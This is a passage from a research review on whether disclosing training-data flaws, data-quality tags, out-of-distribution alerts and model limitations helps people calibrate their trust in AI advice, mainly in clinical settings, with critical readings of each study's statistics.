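In the MedAssist survey, each physician judged only one fictional patient. In an experiment with photographs, people answered many questions with known answers, so the results can show whether information about a model changes how often people follow right and wrong advice. Other studies outside medicine examined how people react when a system's data are plainly bad, and whether they use a data-quality score. Most of the AI studies date from 2020 to 2023, and they tested members of the public rather than clinicians.

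### Four videos about a model

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave 175 adults two tasks. In one, participants decided which of two similar animals, such as a leopard or a jaguar, appeared in a photograph. In the other, they decided which of two photographs contained more people. Participants received advice from real image-recognition models, and the researchers picked the questions so that half the advice was wrong.

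Each task had four sets of pictures, which the researchers randomly matched with four treatments. Participants had no advice for one set and advice alone for another. For the third set they had advice and four short videos that they could watch or skip, and for the fourth they had advice and had to watch all four videos. The videos covered the model's training data, its architecture (how its neural network is built), its accuracy on similar pictures, and its output for the current question, such as the probability it gave each animal.

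| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Right advice followed | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Rise in agreement with optional videos | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Rise in agreement with compulsory videos | 3.7 points | 8.0 points |

The advice itself had a large effect. On the animal questions with wrong advice, the wrong answer was chosen 42% of the time by people who did not see the advice and 78% of the time by people who did. On the crowd questions, the rates were 29% and 65%.

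The videos had a much smaller effect, and only the 8-point rise was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The other rises may also be real. Suresh and colleagues describe their tests as within-subject, but the published figures match tests that treat one person's answers under different treatments as if they came from different people. Such tests tend to miss small effects.

People followed both right and wrong advice more often when they had the videos, so the videos did not help them tell the two apart. The videos about accuracy gave figures from 72% to 93% for different sets of pictures, but the people who watched them did not follow the advice more often for the sets on which the model did better.

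However, following more of the advice was reasonable. According to the videos, the models were right at least as often as the average participant working alone, and usually more often. Participants could not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the advice was right only half the time, and received no feedback that would have revealed this.

The choice of questions also affects how harmful the extra agreement looks. If a model is right 85% of the time, someone who follows both its right and its wrong advice 8 percentage points more often gains 6.8 right answers per 100 questions and loses 1.2. If the model is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. The videos did not improve calibration in either case, but they might still have improved people's answers in ordinary use.

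### The video about training data

Suresh and colleagues conclude that all four kinds of information increased trust. For training data, they base this on comparing questions for which people had watched the data video with those for which they had not. People who had just watched it were more likely to follow wrong advice that showed no sign of being unusual (p = 0.026). They also followed correct advice more often, but that difference was not significant.

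This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data video. When the videos were optional, people chose what to watch, and someone who could not tell a leopard from a jaguar had more reason both to watch a video and to follow the advice. When the videos were compulsory, everyone watched all four, so any of them could have caused the rise. The result is also one of 12 such comparisons (four videos and three kinds of advice) and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that number.

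The experiment shows that a bundle of information, including some about training data, made people follow crowd-counting advice more often. It does not isolate the effect of the data video, because the researchers did not randomly assign each video independently of the others.

The crowd task could also have tested whether people can apply facts about training data to particular cases. The model was trained on pictures of crowds from the web, but two of the four sets came from cameras in Venice and Shanghai. Suresh and colleagues do not report whether anyone trusted the model less on those two sets, as an attentive viewer might have.

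### Wrong advice that looked unusual

Half of the wrong advice came with what Suresh and colleagues call an abnormality. In the crowd task, one or both photographs were dark, blurry or otherwise flawed. In the animal task, the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. The photograph could look ordinary, and the problem was visible only in the video about the prediction.

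People followed abnormal wrong advice less often than normal-looking wrong advice: 71.6% against 84.6% for animals, and 59.4% against 69.7% for crowds. They still followed it most of the time. (The p-values for animals seem to have the wrong labels, since the paper gives the larger of two gaps the weaker p-value, but both gaps are significant either way.)

The drop does not show that disclosure worked. People who watched the video about the prediction were slightly more likely to follow abnormal wrong advice than people who did not, although the difference was not significant. The photographs may have caused the drop instead. Suresh and colleagues checked that the questions with right and wrong advice were equally hard for people working alone, but they did not report separate figures for the abnormal questions. If the right answer was easier to see in those photographs, people would have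 rejected more of the wrong advice without noticing anything odd about the model.

Mathematical skill may have made a difference. In the animal task, people who did well on a maths and logic test rejected more of the abnormal wrong advice after watching the video about the prediction, while people who did badly followed more of it. But the researchers split participants into five groups of 19 to 59 people, and the improvement was significant in only one (p = 0.043). Self-assessed expertise was a poor guide to skill, as more people with low scores on machine learning called themselves experts than people with medium or high scores.

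### Bail decisions based on unbalanced data

The videos described the models' data neutrally. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) also showed people data with obvious faults. The 27 participants, about a third of whom had some training in machine learning, read about four fictional uses of AI: recommending bail decisions, recognising facial expressions, assessing university applications and identifying speakers. For each use, participants could open questions and answers about how the data had been collected, whom the data covered, what they were suitable for and what problems they had.

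The data for bail and facial expressions had what Anik and Bunt call red flags, such as small samples, too few people from some groups and known errors. The data for the other two systems were fairly balanced. Participants rated each system on six statements about trust, which gave a score between 6 and 42. The median was 31 for balanced data and 26.5 for flawed data (p < 0.001). Fairness ratings fell further, from 22.5 to 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28.

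Participants trusted the systems with worse data less, as calibration requires. But the same two systems always had the flawed data, and people may distrust a system that helps decide who goes to jail more than one that recognises voices, whatever its data. Swapping the data descriptions between systems for half the participants would have separated the effect of data quality from the effect of the system's purpose.

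Anik and Bunt also had no group that read about the systems without seeing the explanations. Even the score for flawed data was slightly above the midpoint of the scale (24), and it is unclear what it would have been without disclosure. One participant guessed that it would have been higher. This person had imagined that a clever algorithm prepared the data and was disappointed to learn that the developers had used online workers.

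In interviews, 18 of the 27 participants called the make-up of the data the most influential information. Two participants with machine-learning experience said they would look for people like themselves in the data. One imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by a university's software and finding that only 1% of the training data came from Indians. Most of the healthcare workers using EXMOS did not relate the dataset to an individual in this way. Doing so was easier here because the explanation gave each group's share of the data, so a reader could check how well a particular person's group was represented.

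### Photographs with the wrong labels

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested an even more obvious flaw, wrong labels in the training data. They told 430 online participants about a fictional AI that reads emotions in faces and had learned from photographs labelled by volunteers. Some participants saw a sample with every label correct, while others saw one with half the labels wrong, with smiling faces labelled "sad" and unhappy ones labelled "happy".

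Participants then rated how credible the training data were on a seven-point scale, and the sample with correct labels scored about three points higher. The effect of label quality on trust did not differ significantly between participants who had labelled some photographs themselves and those who had only watched others do it.

Next, a third of the participants saw the AI classify four faces correctly. Another third saw it classify two White people correctly and two Black people wrongly, and the rest saw no examples. Everyone then rated their cognitive trust (in the AI's competence and reliability), their affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and what Chen and Sundar call behavioural trust (willingness to act on its advice). All three were questionnaire ratings, so "behavioural trust" here means intention, not actual reliance. The table shows estimated cognitive trust on a scale from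 1 to 7.

| Credibility of the data in the participant's view | No examples | All four faces right | Both Black faces wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

People's view of the AI's data strongly affected their cognitive trust before they had seen the AI at work, but had almost no effect once they had seen it fail on Black faces. They gave the failure more weight than the data, which seems sensible.

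The other two ratings showed a different pattern. Good labels raised willingness to follow the AI by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, even among people who had seen the biased results. Chen and Sundar warn that users may therefore trust such a system blindly.

That claim is too strong. Across the whole experiment, willingness to follow the AI averaged 3.06 out of 7 and affective trust averaged 2.59, so most people were reluctant to depend on it. Someone who has seen a system fail twice may also reasonably think better of it if its labels are all correct than if half are wrong.

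Part of the contrast between the three ratings may come from the questionnaire. After dropping unsuitable items, Chen and Sundar measured cognitive trust with five negative statements and reversed the scores. They don't mention reversing the scores for the other two ratings or for the credibility of the data. If they weren't reversed, people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on credibility, affective trust and willingness to act, but low on cognitive trust. This would inflate the links between credibility and both affective trust and willingness to act, and weaken the link between credibility and cognitive trust.

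The experiment shows that people notice bad data when they can see the mistakes, but few real flaws are this visible. If 5% of a dataset's labels were wrong, a random sample of ten photographs would contain no mistakes about 60% of the time, so a developer could honestly display a perfect sample. Chen and Sundar recommend that designers use cues that "tout the credibility" of labelled data, but such cues would raise trust whether or not the rest of the labels were accurate.

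### Red lights on rental listings

Researchers in business computing had been studying a simpler form of disclosure since the late 1990s. They attached data-quality tags to database columns and checked whether the tags changed people's decisions. The results are relevant to overall grades like the one EXMOS displayed, which can affect trust or decisions only if people use them.

*The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes* (Shanks, 2001) found that data-quality tags changed people's choices when the software sorted the options by one criterion at a time, but not when it added up each option's scores on all the criteria. *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality* (Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou, 2003) found that professionals used the tags more than novices. It recommended tags for managers who lack experience in the field the data concern.

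Price and Shanks (2011), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, suspected that unclear tags had distorted the results of earlier experiments, which had labelled data with words like "reliability" and a number without explaining either. They interviewed nine people who made decisions from data at work. The interviewees wanted simple traffic lights and an explanation of how someone had arrived at each rating. One would not trust any quality rating without that explanation. The same objection applies to a data-quality score that combines six problems in a single figure.

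Price and Shanks then asked 62 postgraduate students to choose a flat from a database of 100. Thirty-three of them saw a traffic light showing how accurate each column was, and the light for commuting time was red. The researchers had designed the listings so the flat that looked best overall was a worse choice for anyone who took the red light into account.

| | Without tags | With tags | p |
|---|---|---|---|
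| Chose the most popular flat (scores added up) | 12 of 15 | 8 of 16 | 0.17 |
| Chose the most popular flat (one criterion at a time) | 7 of 14 | 6 of 17 | 0.65 |

Price and Shanks report no evidence that the tags changed the preferred choice, but the groups were tiny. In the first row, the share choosing the popular flat fell from 80% to 50%. A study of this size would miss a true difference that large more than half the time, so the tags may well have influenced some people.

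Only two of the 33 students ignored commuting time because of its red light, although all but one of those who kept using it understood what the light meant. Most explained that commuting time was too important to leave out. Some planned to check it when they visited the flat, and one said that no better information was available.

These are good reasons. An inaccurate commuting time still gives some indication of how far away a flat is, and it would often be best to give it less weight. Users of the version of the software that added up scores could not do this, because they could only include a column or leave it out. A clinician who sees that a model's insulin data are poor is in a similar position if she can only accept or reject its prediction.

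The students did notice the tags. Those using the version that added up scores took about 54% longer with tags than without (p = 0.046). The students' confidence did not change significantly in either version. In a follow-up study, Price and Shanks asked people to think aloud and found that tags made them think more early on and start considering particular options later. On a busy ward, the extra time could be a serious problem if the decision stays the same.

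### Why an admitted flaw can reassure

None of these experiments found that disclosing a plain flaw raised average trust. But disclosure reassured some participants, and there are three plausible explanations for this.

People may take information as a sign of competence. A developer who describes the data at length seems to know what they are doing, so detail may raise trust even if it is not evidence of the quality of the predictions. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), cited by Suresh and colleagues, in which people followed a model's advice more often when they received more information about it, even if the information was fake.

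A more recent study also fits this explanation. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either summaries or detailed accounts of the data behind several AI systems. Both contained the same core facts, but the detailed accounts led to higher trust and made people feel they understood the systems better. People preferred the detailed accounts even though they took more mental effort.

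In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), the same researchers warn that such results can look like a success when people have only become more confident in their own understanding. They had tried to test understanding by asking participants to criticise the systems, but participants drew different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. Nobody had to make a consequential decision, so it is unknown whether the extra trust would have led to overreliance. The details may also have given people good reasons for trust that the summaries left out.

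The competence explanation does not hold for everyone. The longer description of MedAssist had no clear effect on physicians' trust, although extra detail reassured members of the public who played patients. Suresh and colleagues also cite research in which too much information lowered people's trust, particularly when a system's output contradicted their expectations.

A second explanation is that people take disclosure as a sign of honesty. If a developer admits that some groups are missing from the data, a reader may conclude that the developer has nothing worse to hide. Five of the 27 participants in Anik and Bunt's 2021 study reasoned this way, saying that the mere existence of an explanation made them trust the systems more. One trusted them more "because they released this information".

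The other 22 said their trust depended on what the explanations contained. One of them credited the developers for being open about a 3.7% margin of error, but thought that margin was unacceptable for facial recognition and saw no reason to trust the system more.

The 2012 experiment with drug trials also counts against the candour explanation, because internists were less willing to prescribe a drug when the abstract disclosed industry funding than when it named no funder. The disclosure gave them a reason to suspect bias, which outweighed any credit for honesty. The lower ratings for unbalanced data and wrong labels suggest the same. When readers can see why a flaw matters, it probably influences them more than the developer's openness does.

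The third explanation is that people assume a problem has been dealt with once it has been found. A nurse who reads that software detected 374 impossible insulin values may suppose that it also corrected them. The evidence is limited and mostly anecdotal. An EXMOS interviewee trusted the system more after removing extreme values, but that person had dealt with the problem. In a study of warnings about unusual patients, one physician trusted a system more because it flagged its own anomaly.

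The closest evidence from outside medicine is a remark by one of the students choosing a flat, who thought that even a wrong commuting time was "probably not too far off". Believing that an error is small is slightly different from believing that someone has fixed it, but either belief would lead a person to read a warning, understand it and carry on as before.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by varying how they disclose a single flaw. If people respond to signs of competence, adding irrelevant technical detail should raise their trust. If they respond to candour, they should trust a system more when its developer reports the flaw than when an outside inspector finds it. If they assume that someone has fixed the problem, saying that nobody has fixed it should remove the reassurance. Developers could already say this in their disclosures where it is true.

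## Warnings that a particular patient's data are unusual

A grade for a whole dataset leaves clinicians to work out which predictions to doubt. Software can help by comparing each new patient with the training data and warning the clinician when the patient looks different. In the interview study *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, most participants wanted clinicians to be able to compare an individual patient with the people in the training data.

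These warnings can improve calibration only if the software flags the right patients and clinicians respond sensibly, and both are in doubt. Detectors easily recognise wildly unsuitable data but often miss subtler differences. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, withholding unreliable predictions prevented some errors but led them to leave more patients untreated.

### How software recognises an unusual patient

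Computer scientists call the task of identifying unusual data out-of-distribution detection. A common method calculates the patient's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the patient's values lie from the averages in the training data, taking into account how widely each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The distance therefore reflects unusual combinations of values as well as extreme ones.

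Suppose body mass index and skin-fold thickness have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, so women who are high on one are usually high on the other. Anna is two standard deviations above average on both. Beth is two above average on body mass index and two below on skin-fold thickness. For two measurements, the formula is:

Squared distance = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the patient's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. Anna's squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 4.4, so her distance is 2.1. Beth's squared distance is (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 40, so her distance is 6.3.

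If developers want the software to accept 95% of patients like those in the training data, the distance limit for two normally distributed measurements is about 2.4. Anna passes and Beth triggers an alert. Beth may have an unusual build, or the clinic's software may have entered a zero for a missing skin-fold measurement, as in the Pima data. The distance would be the same in either case, so someone has to check her record.

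For images, detectors can apply the same idea to numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its prediction. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how far these numbers were from the closest typical pattern for any diagnosis. They also used Gram matrices to check whether features of the image occurred together in combinations outside the range in the training data.

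Park and colleagues converted the result into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, similar to the reliability score other researchers have shown to users of a skin-cancer model. The 95% of familiar inputs that fall within the limit receive scores from 90 to 100, and inputs beyond it receive lower scores. A score of 95 means that the input resembles the training data, not that the prediction has a 95% chance of being right.

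Software can also detect unusual patients by compressing each patient's record into a few numbers, trying to rebuild the record from them, and measuring the error. It learns to do this from the training data, so it rebuilds unfamiliar patients' records badly. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) weight the error in each measurement by that measurement's importance to the prediction. An error of 0.8 in a skin-fold measurement with a weight of 0.05 adds 0.04 to the total, while an error of 0.3 in glucose with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.15. The weighting partly solves a problem with dataset-level disclosure, where clinicians can't tell whether a flaw concerns a variable the model uses.

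### Detectors often miss subtle differences

Park and colleagues tested three health models on data similar to their training data and on data from other sources. They set the detectors of unusual data to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Unfamiliar inputs flagged (distance / Gram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.05% | Another set of skin images | 74.00% | 10% / 26% |
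| Lung sounds | 78.50% | Recordings from a different stethoscope | 2.10% | 46% / 42% |
| Parkinson's disease | 82.01% | Healthy people imitating tremors | 26.67% | 98% / 99% |

The skin model also classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Both detectors flagged at least 95% of the faces, and did as well with pictures of things like frogs and trucks. But when the new images showed skin lesions, the detectors missed about three-quarters or more of the images, even though the model's accuracy on them was 18 points lower.

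Some of that drop may come from differences in the mix of diagnoses and in how doctors had labelled them, but a fall of this size is realistic. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, reports that the balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across diagnoses) of the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more varied images. An unusual image in a clinic is far more likely to come from a different camera than to show an unrelated subject such as a frog, so the detectors were weakest on the kind of image clinics would most need them to flag.

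### What members of the public said they would do

Park and colleagues tested how people respond to the score by recruiting 192 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk. (The paper's counts of 155 men and 67 women add up to 222.) Each participant saw 24 hypothetical results from models for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Half the results came with a score, and both halves included familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers described every model as 90% accurate. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and said whether they would see a doctor.

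Park and colleagues conclude that participants were willing to act on results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. However, participants were only stating what they intended to do. They knew that the data were not their own, and their answers had no consequences.

The paper also leaves unclear whether trust rose or fell when scores were low. The researchers write in one passage that trust was higher with the score, and in another that it fell when the score was low. They report effect sizes but no average ratings. The effect of showing the score was 0.475 for familiar inputs, 0.317 for unfamiliar ones and 0.393 for both together. If trust had risen for familiar inputs and fallen for unfamiliar ones, the two changes would have largely cancelled out in the combined figure. That figure is instead midway between the other two, which suggests that trust rose in both cases or that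 the researchers reversed the low-score ratings before combining them.

Disregarding a low-score result can also be dangerous. If an app classifies a mole as malignant with a score of 10, the low score means that the photograph is unlike those in the app's training data. The mole may still be cancer, so the person should take a better photograph or see a doctor. Anyone who became less willing to see a doctor because of the low score may have chosen wrongly.

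After each set of results, participants chose which of five new inputs they expected to score highly. Their choices matched the correct ones fairly well, with an overlap of 0.64 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Calibrated trust depends on being able to make this kind of prediction. But participants took no such test before seeing any scores, so they may simply have recognised poor photographs.

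### Physicians' reactions to four kinds of alert

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) studied four radiologists and four other physicians as they used mock-ups of an AI tool that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some alerts flagged very high or very low confidence. An explanation alert flagged heat maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs. An input alert flagged X-rays unlike the training data. For this alert, the researchers picked images that looked like children's X-rays.

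Four physicians reported ignoring the AI's suggestion because of the input alert. All four non-radiologists wanted such alerts, but only one radiologist did. One participant interpreted the alert as intended, reasoning that the model had seen few children and so deserved less confidence. Another thought the AI was making excuses for itself, which was "more of a nuisance than anything".

A third physician said that the model's confidence "really says everything that I need to know". This is mistaken if the patient comes from a group missing from the training data, because a model can give a confident prediction for a kind of input it was never trained on. The physician's view is more reasonable for patients from the same population as the training data. Wang and colleagues compared how well different measures separated wrong predictions from right ones. On lung-cancer data, their measure had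 an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.814 for entropy, a simple measure of how uncertain a prediction is. On colorectal-cancer data, both scored 0.812.

One physician said the explanation alert "improved my confidence in the AI's abilities" because the AI had at least identified that the heat map was probably in the wrong place. That is a fair reason to think better of the alerts, but not to trust the prediction that came with one. The word "unusual" also doesn't make it obvious that a result is less reliable. Another physician found the wording confusing because it seemed to describe an exceptional case in which the AI had reached a brilliant conclusion.

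Alerts appeared with both correct and incorrect predictions, so ignoring the AI did not always help. Radensky and colleagues did not test whether the input alert made diagnoses more accurate. They also chose the unusual X-rays by hand, which avoided the errors a real detector would make.

### An accuracy test without the input alert

In their second study, Radensky and colleagues tested only the confidence alerts, partly because the others needed redesigning. Thirty-three radiologists judged nine X-rays using an AI with alerts and nine using one without them. They rated their suspicion of pneumonia from 1 to 7 before and after seeing each of the AI's suggestions, and the researchers measured how far each rating moved towards the correct answer.

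The alerts made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. After correction for multiple testing, the p-values were 0.69 and 0.93 for high-confidence alerts and 1.0 for low-confidence ones. The radiologists did not significantly prefer the AI with alerts either (p = 0.44).

Radensky and colleagues suggest several reasons. Both versions displayed the flagged confidence levels (51%, 56%, 96% and 99%), so the alerts added little. The X-rays were probably easy, since the researchers had kept only those on which five experts agreed. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, participants were right, on average, about seven of the eight X-rays with extreme confidence levels. The alerts were also less prominent than in the first study.

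The test was also weak. Each comparison used one pair of X-rays per radiologist, and the published statistics imply that fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists moved by different amounts with and without the alert. The result therefore provides little evidence about confidence alerts in harder cases, and none about warnings that a patient is unusual.

### Missing values and blind spots on a clinical dashboard

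Clinicians may also discover a weakness in a patient's data without an alert. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 nephrology and obstetrics clinicians who used a dashboard called AICare. It showed how a patient's estimated risk (of death within a year in nephrology, of premature birth in obstetrics) had changed over time and which measurements had most influenced it. Each clinician judged five patients with the dashboard and five without it.

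Clinicians' confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with the dashboard (p = 0.018). Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the researchers analysed it for only eight clinicians, and a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Trust in AICare averaged 5.18 out of 7. The researchers measured trust only once, so the evidence that seeing the data could erode it comes from interviews.

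One obstetrician became sceptical of how the system filled in missing values. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard, which showed how much the prediction depended on those values. A resident pointed to "observational blind spots", such as swelling or subtle changes in mental state, which a doctor can see at the bedside but which are not available to the model.

The obstetrician had good reason to ask, because AICare's developers filled gaps with methods that included carrying forward the patient's last value and inserting the median (the middle value among patients). Suppose a woman's cervix measured 35 mm at 20 weeks of pregnancy and nobody has measured it since. By 28 weeks it may be much shorter, which would raise her risk of premature birth, but the model would still receive 35 mm. Inserting the median instead makes an untested patient look typical. A detector based on distance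 could then rate a patient with many missing values as especially familiar, so the system would need a separate warning about missing data.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how much worse the predictions were for patients with filled-in values, so it is unclear whether she should have trusted them less. The obstetrics model was weaker overall, with an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.898 for the nephrology model. Trust was also lower in obstetrics (4.42) than in the two nephrology departments (5.54 and 5.07). Well-calibrated trust would be lower for the weaker model, but only three obstetricians took part.

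The resident's doubt is easier to justify and to apply. A doctor who notices swelling knows that the model's prediction does not account for it, and can distrust that prediction without distrusting the model for every patient.

A chief physician also lost trust in AICare, objecting that its written summary flagged digestive disease when the patient's value for it was zero. A language model had written the summary from the risk model's output, so the mistake is a better reason to distrust the summary than the risk estimate.

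### When a model withholds its prediction

The closest recent test of a case-level warning is an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. An AI model scored each condition separately.

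Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with the AI. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, they replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". They also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden, to imitate an imperfect detector.

Of the treatment decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, clinicians got 62% right when working alone and 50% right when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions partly reversed this drop, but clinicians then failed to treat a condition significantly more often than when they worked alone, especially if they had never used AI in practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may be more harmful than overtreating it.

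Everyone in the group with withheld predictions had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was unlikely. Or a doctor who saw a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure may have settled for pneumonia. The three patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the later errors.

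The experiment shows that clinicians told to rely on their own judgement may not decide as they would have without AI. It cannot show how well a real warning would work, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real detector would withhold many more correct predictions and fail to withhold many wrong ones. The experiment also did not test showing a prediction together with a warning, which would let clinicians give the prediction less weight instead of losing it.

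### False alarms and false reassurance

Park and colleagues' skin-lesion figures suggest how often a real detector could mislead clinicians. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 images, 20 of them from an unfamiliar source. The better detector would flag about five of those 20 and 49 of the 980 familiar images, so about nine in ten alerts would be false.

Clinicians who see mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. Radensky and colleagues acknowledge that their first study probably showed alerts more often than a real system would, which may have made the alerts more irritating. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), a robotics paper, lists a low false-alarm rate as one of three requirements for a warning system. But if developers raise the threshold for showing a warning to prevent false alarms, the system will also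 miss more unusual patients.

Alerts add less where people would notice the problem anyway. Physicians in Radensky and colleagues' first study often spotted misplaced heat maps without help. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), people predicting whether defendants would reoffend followed wrong AI advice less often when the defendants were unlike those in the training data. But people guessing professions from short biographies agreed with the AI more often when the biographies were unlike those in the training data.

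Missing an unusual image creates a different risk. If 200 of the clinic's 1,000 images come from the unfamiliar source, the detector flags 52 of them and misses 148. Clinicians who know that the software flags unusual images may assume that those 148 are typical and trust the predictions more than they would without a detector.

The alert also separates correct predictions from incorrect ones only modestly. If the model's accuracy on each source is the same for flagged and unflagged images, it is correct on about 82% of flagged images and 89% of the others. Ignoring every flagged prediction would help only a clinician who is right more than 82% of the time without the model.

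Displays of uncertainty can also raise trust overall. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed areas that an AI had outlined on MRI scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement if the display directed the physicians to the doubtful areas, but they could also mean that the physicians checked less carefully. The clinicians in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) likewise rated graphs of a model's uncertainty as clear and trustworthy, but these ratings do not show that they would rely on the model at the right times.

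### Warnings that identify the missing information

A warning may be more useful if it shows where the uncertainty comes from. In a user study with medical experts, Wang and colleagues compared showing an uncertainty score alone with also showing how much each measurement contributed to the score. They report that the breakdown increased the experts' confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in wrong ones.

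One of their examples is a 71-year-old man whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The uncertainty score was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes or no was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. The warning had pointed to missing information that the doctor could get by asking the patient.

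*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) makes a similar distinction for medical language models, which can request more information about a patient or hand the case to a clinician. It cites research in which such models often answered even when they could abstain. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* made the same complaint about imaging software: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

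## Explaining a skin-cancer model's limitations to the public

Developers can also tell users in advance what a model does badly. In 2026, researchers in Germany tested this on 418 UK adults and compared their trust with the model's performance, which few studies of disclosure have done. People who learned about the model's limitations trusted its predictions slightly more than those given only basic information, but the study did not establish that learning the limitations brought their trust closer to the model's accuracy.

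All participants were members of the public. An experiment in Nature Medicine that compared laypeople with primary care physicians gives some idea of whether clinicians would react the same way.

### Fifteen skin lesions and five introductions

The researchers recruited a sample that matched the UK population in sex, age and region, although two-thirds had a university degree. Participants first learned a rule of thumb for spotting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: look for asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter and changes over time. They then rated 15 predictions from a model based on SkinSplain, a research tool for analysing skin lesions.

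Each case came with a malignancy score, which estimated how likely the lesion was to be cancer, and a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. It also came with a reliability score, which reflected how closely the image resembled the training data. The reliability score is a case-level disclosure, but everyone saw it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

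The groups received different introductions to the model. One group received only basic information. Another learned about the model's limitations, namely that a small rotation, some blurring or a change in brightness could alter a prediction. The remaining groups saw favourable examples of the model's predictions, unfavourable examples, or both. The researchers also randomly gave each person one of five sets of cases, and the model did better on some sets than on others.

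Someone who knew about these limitations could discount a prediction made from a visibly blurred photograph. Apart from such cases, the limitations apply to almost any picture, so knowing about them does little to help people decide which predictions to doubt. More specific information may work better. In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, explanations of where and why a model might err helped users calibrate their trust.

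### Six benchmarks for calibration

For each case, participants used three 0-to-100 sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. After the last case, they filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their general trust in the system. The researchers converted all the ratings to the same scale and calculated how far they were from six measures of the model's performance. A smaller distance meant better calibration.

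The benchmarks included accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, and the choice between them can change the result. Suppose six of a person's 15 lesions are malignant, and the model flags five lesions, four of them correctly. Its precision is the share of flagged lesions that are malignant (4 of 5, or 80%). Its recall is the share of malignant lesions that it flags (4 of 6, or 67%). Its accuracy is the share of all lesions that it classifies correctly (12 of 15, or 80%), since it raised one false alarm and missed two cancers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 73%.

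If this person's average trust is 70, it is ten points from the model's accuracy but only three from its recall. She may not have had either in mind when she moved the slider. Like other comparisons of averages, the method also doesn't measure resolution.

### Trust was higher after the limitations

The paper's statistical tables give the average trust in each group, before any adjustment for differences between the participants.

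| Introduction | General trust | Trust in individual predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information only | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Favourable examples | 72.1 | 69.8 |
| Unfavourable examples | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| Both kinds of example | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| Limitations | 75.2 | 73.1 |

After the researchers adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust and similar characteristics, the limitation group still trusted individual predictions 5.7 points more than the basic group did (p = 0.027) and thought them 5.6 points more accurate (p = 0.013). The gap in general trust shrank to 4.4 points and was no longer significant.

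These differences are tentative because the basic group could be compared with four others, and a strict correction for that would raise the p-values to about 0.11 and 0.05. But nothing in the results suggests that explaining the limitations lowered trust.

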